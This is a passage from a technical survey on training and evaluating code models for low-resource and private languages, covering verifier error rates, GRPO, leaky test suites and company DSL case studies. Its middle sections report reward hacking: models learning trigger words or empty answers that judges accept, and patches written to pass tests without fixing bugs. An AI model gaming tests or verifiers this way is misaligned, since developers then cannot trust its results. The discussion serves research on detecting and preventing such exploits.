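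An audit of the judge also gives a rough estimate of the flip rate, e, that robust DPO needs. If the judge agrees with an expert on 65 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 56% to 74%, and the correction factor 1/(1 − 2e) could be anywhere from 2 to 9. With 300 pairs, the factor's range narrows to between 2.5 and 5. The expert makes mistakes too. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the two make mistakes independently, 65% agreement means that the judge is right about 69% of the time.

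The audit has to compare individual pairs. In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, GPT-5 mini spread its ratings over the six-point scale much as the experts did, but on a typical pair it was 1.85 points away from their average. Reporting the results separately for correctness, style and use of libraries also helps, since a judge may be reliable on one but not another.

Sending experts only the pairs on which several judges disagree would miss the mistakes the judges share, such as favoring Python-like code. Kohli's 9% error rate on unanimous verdicts is a reason to reserve some expert time for a random sample of pairs on which all the judges agree.

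If two experts are available, they should both label some of the same pairs. With fifty shared pairs, they could measure agreement of around 83% only to within about 10 points, but the disagreements are still useful because the experts can discuss each one and decide whether somebody made a mistake or they have different tastes. They can turn the mistakes into instructions for less skilled raters and the agreed conventions into a written rubric like the one the Racket teachers used. If they still disagree about a pair, the fairest label is a tie.

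A team with only one expert can ask that expert to label some pairs again a few weeks later, without showing the first labels. This measures carelessness and changes of mind, but it doesn't detect unusual tastes that the expert applies consistently. Programmers elsewhere who use the language may be willing to review the rubric, since that takes far less time than labelling hundreds of pairs.

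## What errors in tests and judges do to reinforcement learning

A verifier in reinforcement learning can reward a wrong program (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). These errors often occur at different rates and do different amounts of damage. By contrast, a single flip rate is enough to describe errors in preference labels, which can be wrong only by favoring the worse program.

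Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines them into one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs it rewards, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs it rewards. J is TPR minus FPR, so it is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards programs at random, and negative for one that rewards wrong programs more often than correct ones. The model-written Verilog testbenches that Huang and colleagues measured had a J of about 0.81, while GPT-4-turbo had a J of only 0.22 as a judge of Java functions.

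### Why J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J enters the GRPO update. They assume that errors are random, so every correct program has the same chance of a reward, and so does every wrong one. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the average reward is

q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR = FPR + J · p.

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO's advantage formula then gives

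expected advantage of a correct answer = (TPR − q) / σ = J(1 − p) / σ,

expected advantage of a wrong answer = (FPR − q) / σ = −Jp / σ.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves J/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides what happens:

- **J above 0:** correct answers get the higher advantage on average, and training makes them more common.
- **J equal to 0:** correct and wrong answers get the same advantage on average, and the model only drifts at random.
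- **J below 0:** wrong answers get the higher advantage, and accuracy falls towards zero.

As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. At a J of 0.5, for example, Rad and colleagues expect training to need roughly twice as many steps. The prediction has two exceptions. A model that never produces a correct answer has nothing to reinforce, however good the verifier is. And if training penalizes drift from the reference model, the model settles at a point that depends on J, so more steps don't make up for the noise.

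They tested the theory on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from 2024. They ran each program against real tests, randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, and trained the model for 1,410 steps with groups of eight answers. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Pass@1 after training |
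|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory throughout. The experiment can't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs stopped after two passes over the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind.

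The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to a formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts the fastest progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened. The expression J/σ explains the result better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap in expected advantage is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. False positives add rewards to a group that would otherwise have few, which raises σ and shrinks every advantage. By the same formula, false positives slow learning more when the model is right less than half the time, and false negatives slow it more when the model is right more than half the time. A model learning a low-resource language usually starts far below half.

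### A weak starting model

Suppose a verifier rewards 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.9. In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' Fortran run, the model succeeded in 6.64% of its attempts on average and in 0.09% before training. The table shows how this verifier would reward 100,000 programs at each success rate.

| Success rate | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Share of rewards deserved |
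|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 6.64% | 6,308 | 4,668 | 57% |
| 0.09% | 86 | 4,996 | 1.7% |

A 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic. With the Verilog testbenches' error rates and a success rate of 6.64%, only about 30% of the rewards would go to correct programs.

In theory, the model should still learn in the case shown in the last row. A wrong program earns a reward one time in 20, and a correct one 19 times in 20. In a large group, the expected advantage is about +4.1 for a correct program and −0.004 for a wrong one. If the errors are random, the undeserved rewards are spread over many different wrong programs, and each kind of wrong program goes unrewarded far more often than it is rewarded. Over enough attempts, the negative advantages from the unrewarded attempts offset the undeserved rewards, while the rewards for correct programs add up.

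A training run may not provide enough attempts. The Fortran run tested about 172,000 programs. At the untrained model's success rate, that many programs would earn about 150 deserved rewards and 8,600 undeserved ones. If all problems were equally hard, about 81% of groups of 32 would contain a rewarded wrong program, and only 3% would contain a correct one. A perfect verifier would give no signal for most of these groups, whereas this one moves the model in a random direction. The gap in expected advantage would also shrink, to about 72% of its size under a perfect verifier at a success rate of 6.64%, and to only 12% at 0.09%.

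Repeatable errors are a more serious problem. A test suite gives the same wrong program the same verdict every time. Suppose all the false positives come from one kind of wrong program, which the tests always accept. That kind is then rewarded slightly more often than correct programs are. It would also be more than 50 times as common as correct programs at the start. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. J is still 0.9 when training begins, but as the accepted kind spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.05.

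### When errors average out

Gupta and Joshi found the same division in their October 2026 survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false positives that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when these false positives are rare at first. They define an error as random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format.

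Models can tolerate many random errors. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Random errors also lowered final accuracy in studies with a fixed training budget or a penalty for drifting.

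Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, obtained similar results for code. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems and scored its programs by roughly the share of tests they passed. When they reversed every verdict in up to 20% of groups, the final score was within one point of the 89.0% they got without noise. When they did this to 30% of groups, it was about two points lower than without noise. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true losses could be larger.

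Reversing individual verdicts did clearly more harm than reversing all the verdicts in a group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was about 89% when Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts for whole groups and about 86% when they reversed them for single programs or single tests. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2e but still ranks the answers correctly. Reversing individual verdicts changes which answers look best within the group.

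This makes their main result less reassuring when the model is weak. If every program in a group fails every test, as often happens when a model barely knows the language, reversing the group's rewards still gives every program the same reward, so the advantages remain zero. But an incomplete test suite can accept some of the wrong programs and reject others, which pushes the model towards the accepted ones.

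Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, which read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The trained models' best scores were 87.1% with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 70.4% with one of 4 billion. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The model trained with the smaller judge peaked early and then got worse, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They made only one run with each judge, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

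### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) deliberately built systematic errors into a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which correct rewards raise accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can learn to avoid false negatives if the verifier accepts another form of the correct answer. In programming, this could change the model's coding style. For example, if a testbench wrongly rejected designs with an immediate reset, the model would learn to reset only at the clock edge.

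False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the effect depended on how the model tended to use that word. If the word was a harmless opening, the model added it to mostly correct working. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stalled. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. The model tended to use another word when it invented results instead of calculating them, and rewarding that word reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

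Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually died out.

The starting error rate, and therefore J, did not predict the outcome. In another experiment, accuracy plateaued when the verifier accepted sums slightly above or below the right answer. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models ended up worse.

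Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learnt to produce almost nothing except a stock phrase its judge approved, and another experiment where 5 of 10 runs collapsed because the judge accepted empty answers. The risk is also high when a model can alter the software that scores it, which is a reason to keep tests outside the sandbox where the model's programs run.

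### Leaky tests in practice

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that were easy to study. Errors in ordinary test suites could be less harmful, because a wrong program that happens to pass isn't always easy to reproduce on other problems. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered study whose main questions and analyses were fixed before the data existed.

Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used an extended set of about 105 per problem, with everything else the same. Training rewards were 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems. The statistical upper limit on that loss was 0.75 points.

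Much of the additional reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

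These false positives did not become more common during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and its wrong programs varied instead of all using one trick. False positives did not increase over 800 steps in two other small models either, although the experiment could have missed a modest increase in one of them.

The result is encouraging, but the conditions were mild. About half of the programs written during training were correct, so rewards for correct programs could usually counteract rewards for incorrect ones. Training also raised held-out MBPP scores by only 2 to 3 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for leaky tests to prevent. Leaky tests would do much more harm to a model that almost never writes correct Fortran.

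Larger programming tasks leave more room for error. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, revised November 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a real bug in a Python project. The audit asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared their behaviour with that of the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Later models may therefore be able to exploit test suites that today's models cannot.

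These models were looking for gaps in the tests, which models are not asked to do in ordinary training. To see how often wrong solutions pass such tests in normal use, Rajan ran 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix. A model reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, but judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong fixes. Rajan did not test how the wrong fixes affected the trained model.

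### Remedies and what they were tested on

If a team knows the error rates, it can correct the rewards in much the same way as robust DPO corrects preference labels:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J.

Averaged over random errors, this equals 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies this correction to the gradient. The correction is exact for Dr. GRPO and approximate for GRPO, because GRPO also needs an estimate of the standard deviation without errors. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean already removes the constant, so the correction only divides by J, which has the same effect as a larger training step. This can restore training speed, but it doesn't identify which rewards were undeserved.

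Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from this correction, using error rates they estimated on labelled examples. A related method, which corrects only for false negatives, gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers but failed when the reference answers contained the kind of mistakes the model made. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

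Better tests remove errors at the source. In Zhang's study, such tests eliminated the inflated rewards but hardly improved held-out accuracy. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi found that replacing a verifier with a far more accurate one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Adding a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects gained 2.6 to 2.8 points.

Using a model to improve tests can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a model write tests to close the gaps in SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of them failed on the correct fix. Using these tests unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Developers can prevent this by running each new test on a correct program and on the wrong one it should catch, and keeping the test only if the correct program passes and the wrong one fails. With these checks, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of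 324 wrong fixes in the coding model's training data. The checks require a trusted reference solution, which many low-resource problems lack.

An audit before training can show which tests to fix first. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of problems by this measure had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by undeserved rewards during training. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half the false positives.

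The method needs programs that pass. On some hard problems, only one to four of the 16 samples passed, and the audit missed leaks that appeared later. In a language the model barely knows, most problems could be like this. A developer could instead sample from a stronger model or insert bugs into reference solutions, although those programs may fail differently from those the trained model writes. Zhang found 74 more leaky problems by repeating the audit with programs written during training, so it makes sense to repeat it once the model starts to succeed.

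The last remedy is to use a trusted verifier for some of the steps. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on one step in 10 of their arithmetic task, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learnt to combine it with correct answers. Even one step in 10 requires 12,800 trusted verdicts in a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each. No OCaml expert could provide that many, so the trusted check has to be automatic, even if it is slow. It could be a much larger test suite or, for Verilog, a formal proof that two circuits are equivalent.

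Model judges also need protection. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained on meaningless text it had wrongly approved. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found other text that the retrained judge accepted.

### Applying this to low-resource languages

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The code experiments in the papers led by Rad, by Plesner and by Zhang all used Python.

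The choice of model matters because some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one suggestion is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark problems. Part of Qwen's tolerance for errors may therefore come from prior knowledge, and models have much less of it for Fortran than for Python.

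The arithmetic should also hold for low-resource languages, because it does not depend on the language. At the same error rates, a larger share of a weaker model's rewards will be undeserved. If a model is right less than half the time, random false positives will slow its learning more than equally frequent false negatives. Errors in test suites will also recur in OCaml as they do in Python, and GRPO will reinforce whatever the tests accept.

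How often a model would learn to exploit those mistakes is unknown. A model that writes poor OCaml may be unable to produce incorrect programs that pass the tests, and Gupta and Joshi cite cases in which weaker models failed to find an exploit. But they also report that models exploit the verifier most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce, as they usually are in a low-resource language. The Lua models that earned partial credit by printing a fixed string show that a model can find an easy reward in a language it knows poorly, at least when earning it takes almost no knowledge of the language.

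## Private languages that no public model has seen

A language that exists only inside one company has no public code for models to train on and no outside experts to hire, whereas OCaml and Fortran have a little public code and outside programmers who know them. Confidentiality rules may also prevent the company from sending its files to an outside model. The language can change with each release, so last year's correct example may now be wrong.

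The company still has several sources of feedback:

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Which files are well formed | Whether the names exist and the content fits the request |
| Documentation | The meaning of each construct, including new ones | Whether the model applies it correctly |
| Validator, compiler or code generator | Whether a file obeys the rules the tool checks | Whether it is the file someone wanted |
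| Past files and edits | What engineers wrote and changed | The request behind each change |
| Engineers | Judgements of correctness and house style | Volume, since they have little time |
| Usage records | Which suggestions people kept | Why they kept them |

### Editing a whole project at BMW

BMW Financial Services uses a private DSL to describe its finance products in different regional markets. A generator turns the short DSL files into much longer Java and TypeScript code. In simplified form, a file might contain:

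```
entity CarLoan extends FinanceProduct {
  term: Months
  amount: Money
}
```

Adding one attribute can require matching changes in several other files. In *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, Chand, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could make all of these changes from one English instruction. They gave the model the whole project, including folders and file contents, as a single JSON document, and it had to return the updated version.

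The team built 774 training examples and 105 test examples by hand, with help from DSL experts. In each example, the model's task is to create a market, or to add or delete an attribute or product. The average training project had about six files and 200 lines. In 40% of the training examples, the team left out most of the irrelevant files.

The team compared three ways of using two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. They gave the models only the instruction and project, added a summary of the grammar and one worked example, or fine-tuned the models with QLoRA. QLoRA is a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to some of its matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means training 128,000 numbers instead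 of 16 million. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

| Model and help | Exact match | Change similarity | Folder structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 7.6% | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, grammar summary and example | 17.1% | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek, none | 37.1% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek, grammar summary and example | 44.8% | 0.57 | 0.87 |
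| DeepSeek, fine-tuned | 65.7% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

An exact match requires the whole project to equal the reference. Change similarity covers only the lines that should change and penalises errors heavily, so a line that is 90% right scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59. BLEU, a common measure of text overlap, is much less useful here because most of the text should stay the same. It reached 0.99 for the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, even though a third of the projects were not exact matches.

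The grammar summary and example mainly helped Qwen return the right files, while fine-tuning did much more to make the changes correct. Chand and colleagues did not test a larger model or a prompt with several examples, so their results don't show that every company needs to fine-tune.

Four engineers who use the DSL daily then reviewed 20 outputs from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model. They gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, 5 for readability and 4 for completeness. These averages appear to come from one questionnaire per engineer, so each is based on four scores and cannot be used to label individual outputs. The engineers' estimates of the time saved in creating a new market ranged from 5–10% for large markets to 80% if the tool covered every feature.

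The generator accepted 18 of 20 outputs, including all 12 that created a market or deleted something. One of the two failed additions used a nonexistent type, and the other put an attribute where the DSL forbids it. Each needed a one-line fix. With only 20 outputs, the true acceptance rate could be from about 68% to 99%.

### What a grammar guarantees

A company can prevent malformed files with grammar-constrained decoding. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed file and blocks the rest. As Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues explain in *GrammarRL* (2026), it then rescales the probabilities that remain:

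new probability = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens.

For example, an engineer might ask for a `firstPayment` attribute to hold the date of the first payment. Suppose that the grammar lists the valid types, each type is one token, and the model gives most of its probability to a type that doesn't exist:

| Type | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `Day` (does not exist) | 90% | 0% |
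| `Months` | 6% | 60% |
| `Date` | 3% | 30% |
| `Money` | 1% | 10% |

The most likely result is `firstPayment: Months`, which is wrong but well formed, so the generator doesn't catch the error. Without the grammar constraint, the model would probably have written `Day`, which the generator would have rejected.

Most grammars are looser than this and accept any name as a type. Such a grammar would probably have allowed both of BMW's failed additions. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that syntax constraints miss rules that depend on context or meaning, and that enforcing those rules takes much more computation. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports a decoding method that produced 100% valid syntax in every test, but the paper measures separately whether the SQL queries returned the right data.

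Tuccio and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a model to favour the better of its valid outputs. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three language tasks, none of which involved code. Their rewards come from the original model's probabilities, which would be unreliable for a language that model has never seen.

### Rewards from parsers and validators

A company can also use its parser and validator as a reward in reinforcement learning. These tools often report where an error is, so the reward can target the faulty part instead of the whole file. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, give each token its own reward:

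reward = weighted sum of the scores for grammar, style and security, closeness to the original model, and the task.

The grammar check flags individual tokens, and the researchers trace each style or security warning to the code that caused it. They cannot trace test results to specific code, so they spread the test reward evenly over the program.

Despite the title, they tested only Python. On MBPP, the set of basic exercises, pass@1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. Their second experiment is closer to a company DSL because the programs control a robot through special commands, and a simulator checks the programs. The table shows the results on 80 tasks.

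| Model | Python error | Impossible in the simulator | Ran but failed the task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 77 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, after training | 11 | 28 | 27 | 14 |
| 7B, without this training | 5 | 19 | 26 | 30 |

After training, 41 programs ran in the simulator, but only 14 did what the task required. The larger model solved twice as many tasks without this training. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not compare token-level rewards with a single reward for the whole program, so the benefit of rewarding individual tokens is unknown.

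For a private DSL, the company's own parser and validator could replace the Python tools. They would need a separate check on meaning, since a model can pass a validator with an almost empty file, just as other models earned credit for empty programs. In a setup like BMW's, developers could run the generator on both the model's files and the engineers' files, then compare the resulting Java. This would also accept a correct file that differs from the engineers' version only in ways that don't affect the Java.

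### Training on developers' edits at Jane Street

A model trained on past files can learn what good code looks like, but not how to respond to requests. The trading firm Jane Street ran into this problem with OCaml. The language is public, but Jane Street engineer John Crepezzi suspects that the firm has more OCaml code than exists outside it. In his talk *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street* (Crepezzi, 2025), he says that simply training a model on this internal code did not work as hoped.

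The team wanted a model that could turn a short request into an edit of up to 100 lines, possibly across several files. Completed features were often 500 to 1,000 lines long, and the messages attached to smaller saved changes said little about their purpose. The team therefore collected examples from developers' ordinary work:

1. Save a snapshot of each developer's workspace, perhaps every 20 seconds, and record whether the code builds.
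2. Look for periods when the build breaks and then works again, which often contain a single self-contained change.
3. Where a developer repaired a broken build, pair the error message with the repair.
4. Have a language model describe each change in detail, then shorten the description until it resembles a typical request.

After SFT on these examples, the team used reinforcement learning. A service applies each proposed edit to a copy of the code it has already built, then checks whether the result compiles and passes its tests. Crepezzi gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much each stage helped.

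Records of real work also contain habits that a model should not learn. In a separate project, the team spent months training a model on human code reviews, but when they gave it the first piece of code to review, it replied that it would do it tomorrow.

### User acceptance as a preference signal

Once an assistant is in use, people accept or reject its suggestions every day. The largest study of these decisions for a DSL is *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024). It covers a service from Red Hat and IBM that writes Ansible tasks from short descriptions, and analyses 62,099 suggestions made to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. Ansible is public, but a company could collect the same records for a private language.

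| What the user did | Share of suggestions | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not accept it | 34% | Bad example |
| Accepted it and left it unchanged | 40% | Good example |
| Accepted it and made small edits | 9% | Pair: edited version over original |
| Accepted it and changed the module (the command the task runs) or at least half the text | 5% | Pair: edited version over original |
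| Accepted it and then deleted it | 12% | Unclear |

Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions but kept only 49.1% without substantial changes. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that people may find the grey preview text hard to review, so they accept suggestions in order to read them properly. A developer who counted every acceptance as approval would therefore mislabel many suggestions.

Edits are more informative, but some reflect taste. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 20% of these, they switched between modules that could do the same job. In another 20%, they only shortened the name. Ansible's style checker recommends the full name, so a model trained on the shortened names would learn to break a community rule.

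The study also leaves out the 6,786 people who did not return after their first day, some of whom may have disliked the suggestions. It does not measure whether the accepted tasks worked when run. Ratings in the editor were even less useful as feedback on code. Of the negative comments, 66% came from people who could not get the service to work and only 16% concerned poor suggestions.

Acceptance data is much noisier in a small company. The returning Lightspeed users received about 16 suggestions each over 13 months. At that rate, 20 engineers would receive 320. If half the engineers used one model and half used another, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance would be about 11 percentage points. Each person's decisions also tend to be similar, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them would widen the margin to about 17 points. Heavier use would provide more data, but it would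 still mostly reflect the habits of the same few people.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning at Microsoft

Microsoft has a DSL for automating office work, such as sending someone the weather forecast every day. Its syntax borrows from JavaScript, so the main difficulty is choosing the right functions from thousands of services. *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) compares fine-tuning with retrieval. The fine-tuned model was OpenAI's Codex, trained on 67,000 user-created workflows paired with requests written by GPT-4. The retrieval system found the 20 most relevant examples and added them to GPT-4's prompt, along with descriptions of the functions they used.

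*Plan with Code* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) found that retrieval and a fine-tuned model chose equally suitable sequences of functions. The share of workflows with invalid syntax was 5.3 percentage points lower with retrieval, but the share with invented function names was 1.7 points higher. The researchers then removed ten services from the training data to imitate new ones. On requests that needed those services, retrieval scored 7 points higher but made more syntax errors. With retrieval, a company can add a new function's description to the prompt immediately, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training.

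In a later study of the same product, the main argument for fine-tuning was speed. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 68,000 examples. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as GPT-4 with retrieval, scoring 0.72 against 0.70 for choosing the right functions, but its median response time was 1.3 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for GPT-4.

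They also tried to make the model favour one customer's service. Adding 12 examples raised the score on that customer's requests only from 0.06 to 0.07. Paraphrasing them into 64 examples and adding details such as the steps and function names raised it to 0.53, and tagging the customer's requests raised it to 0.65. These scores are rough because the test had no more than 16 requests, paraphrased from four originals.

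### When documentation is enough

A strong model can learn a lot about an unfamiliar language while solving a problem, particularly if it can run code. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024. The agent could search the documentation, run small pieces of code and submit solutions to a set of visible tests, in up to 15 steps per problem. The table shows accuracy on separate hidden tests.

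| Model | No documentation | Repeated document search | Search and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 66% | 82% |

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on Cangjie scored 35%. This doesn't show that training is worse in general, because the researchers did not fine-tune any of the larger models. Qwen3-Max's agent fell from 74% to 54% when it could not run and test code. A company can reproduce this part of the method only if it has something to run the code against.

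Training did better in some tests with FORM, a specialised algebra language from particle physics. FORM is public, but so rare that every model tested without documentation failed all 100 tasks on one benchmark. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,633 examples, using the FORM program to check the code. This model scored 97.7% on 664 fully specified calculations, compared with 75.5% for GLM-5.2, a 756-billion-parameter model given a short syntax guide.

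The advantage disappeared on tutorial tasks that were independent of the training pipeline. The small model solved 6 of 41 and GLM-5.2 solved 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both had only one attempt, so GLM-5.2 could not use error messages as the Cangjie agent did.

The variety of examples mattered more than their number. With 1,158 varied examples, 76% of the small model's programs ran on an open-ended benchmark, compared with 27% for 2,465 examples of one narrow kind. Far fewer programs gave the expected result than ran, partly because many of the instructions were vague.

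*Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning beat retrieval for Solidity, a public language for blockchain programs. The study compared the text of the programs with reference solutions, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the code works.

A company that can use a strong model should therefore start with documentation and a validator the model can call repeatedly. This also suits a language that changes often. Training is more worthwhile when the company must run a small model on its own computers because its files are confidential, when users need answers within a second or two, or when engineers often make the same kinds of change. The BMW results suggest that several hundred carefully made examples can be enough to train a model for a narrow set of edits.

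A company can combine the two approaches by training the model on the stable parts of the language and giving it documentation for new functions. After each release, the company can run its stored examples through the new validator and remove those that fail. The validator won't catch examples that are still valid in form but have changed in meaning, so an engineer has to identify those.

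## Measuring whether the code is what expert programmers want

Most of the scores so far are pass rates, which depend on the problems as well as the model. They also measure only what the tests check, and an experienced OCaml or Verilog programmer looks at much more.

### Benchmarks in many languages

MultiPL-E, the source of many of those scores, translates the Python exercises in HumanEval and MBPP into other languages, so a team can directly compare a model's results in Racket and Python on the same problems. But the problems are short and keep their Python data types, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues consider them too easy for leading models. A model that solves nearly all of them in both Python and Lua may still be much worse at Lua than at Python on harder tasks.

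The same team built Ag-LiveCodeBench-X from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark of recent contest problems. The team dropped 381 of LiveCodeBench's 880 problems because their tests call a Python function, and kept the other 499, whose tests compare printed text. It describes Ag-LiveCodeBench-X as challenging for leading models as of February 2026.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) also converted the problems that call functions, and tested 24 open models in 12 languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored 71% in Python and 54% in Scala, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 66% and 62%. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64% in Python but only 6% in Scala and 3% in Rust, so a good Python score doesn't guarantee a good score in other languages. The 12 languages do not include OCaml, Racket or Fortran.

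### Eighteen domain-specific languages

DSLs are harder to compare because each needs its own simulator, database or proof checker. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,045 papers into 18 application fields and chose one language for each. The languages include Verilog, Structured Text, Terraform for cloud infrastructure, Cypher for graph databases, Solidity for blockchain programs and Lean for mathematical proofs.

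Every program goes through two checks. The syntax check runs the language's own parser or compiler, and the semantic check tests whether the program does its task, for example by simulating a circuit or comparing query results. Seven models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, attempted the tasks without examples in the prompt. On average, 31.4% of programs passed the syntax check and 11.6% passed the semantic check. The table shows semantic scores for six of the languages.

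| Language | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.7 | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
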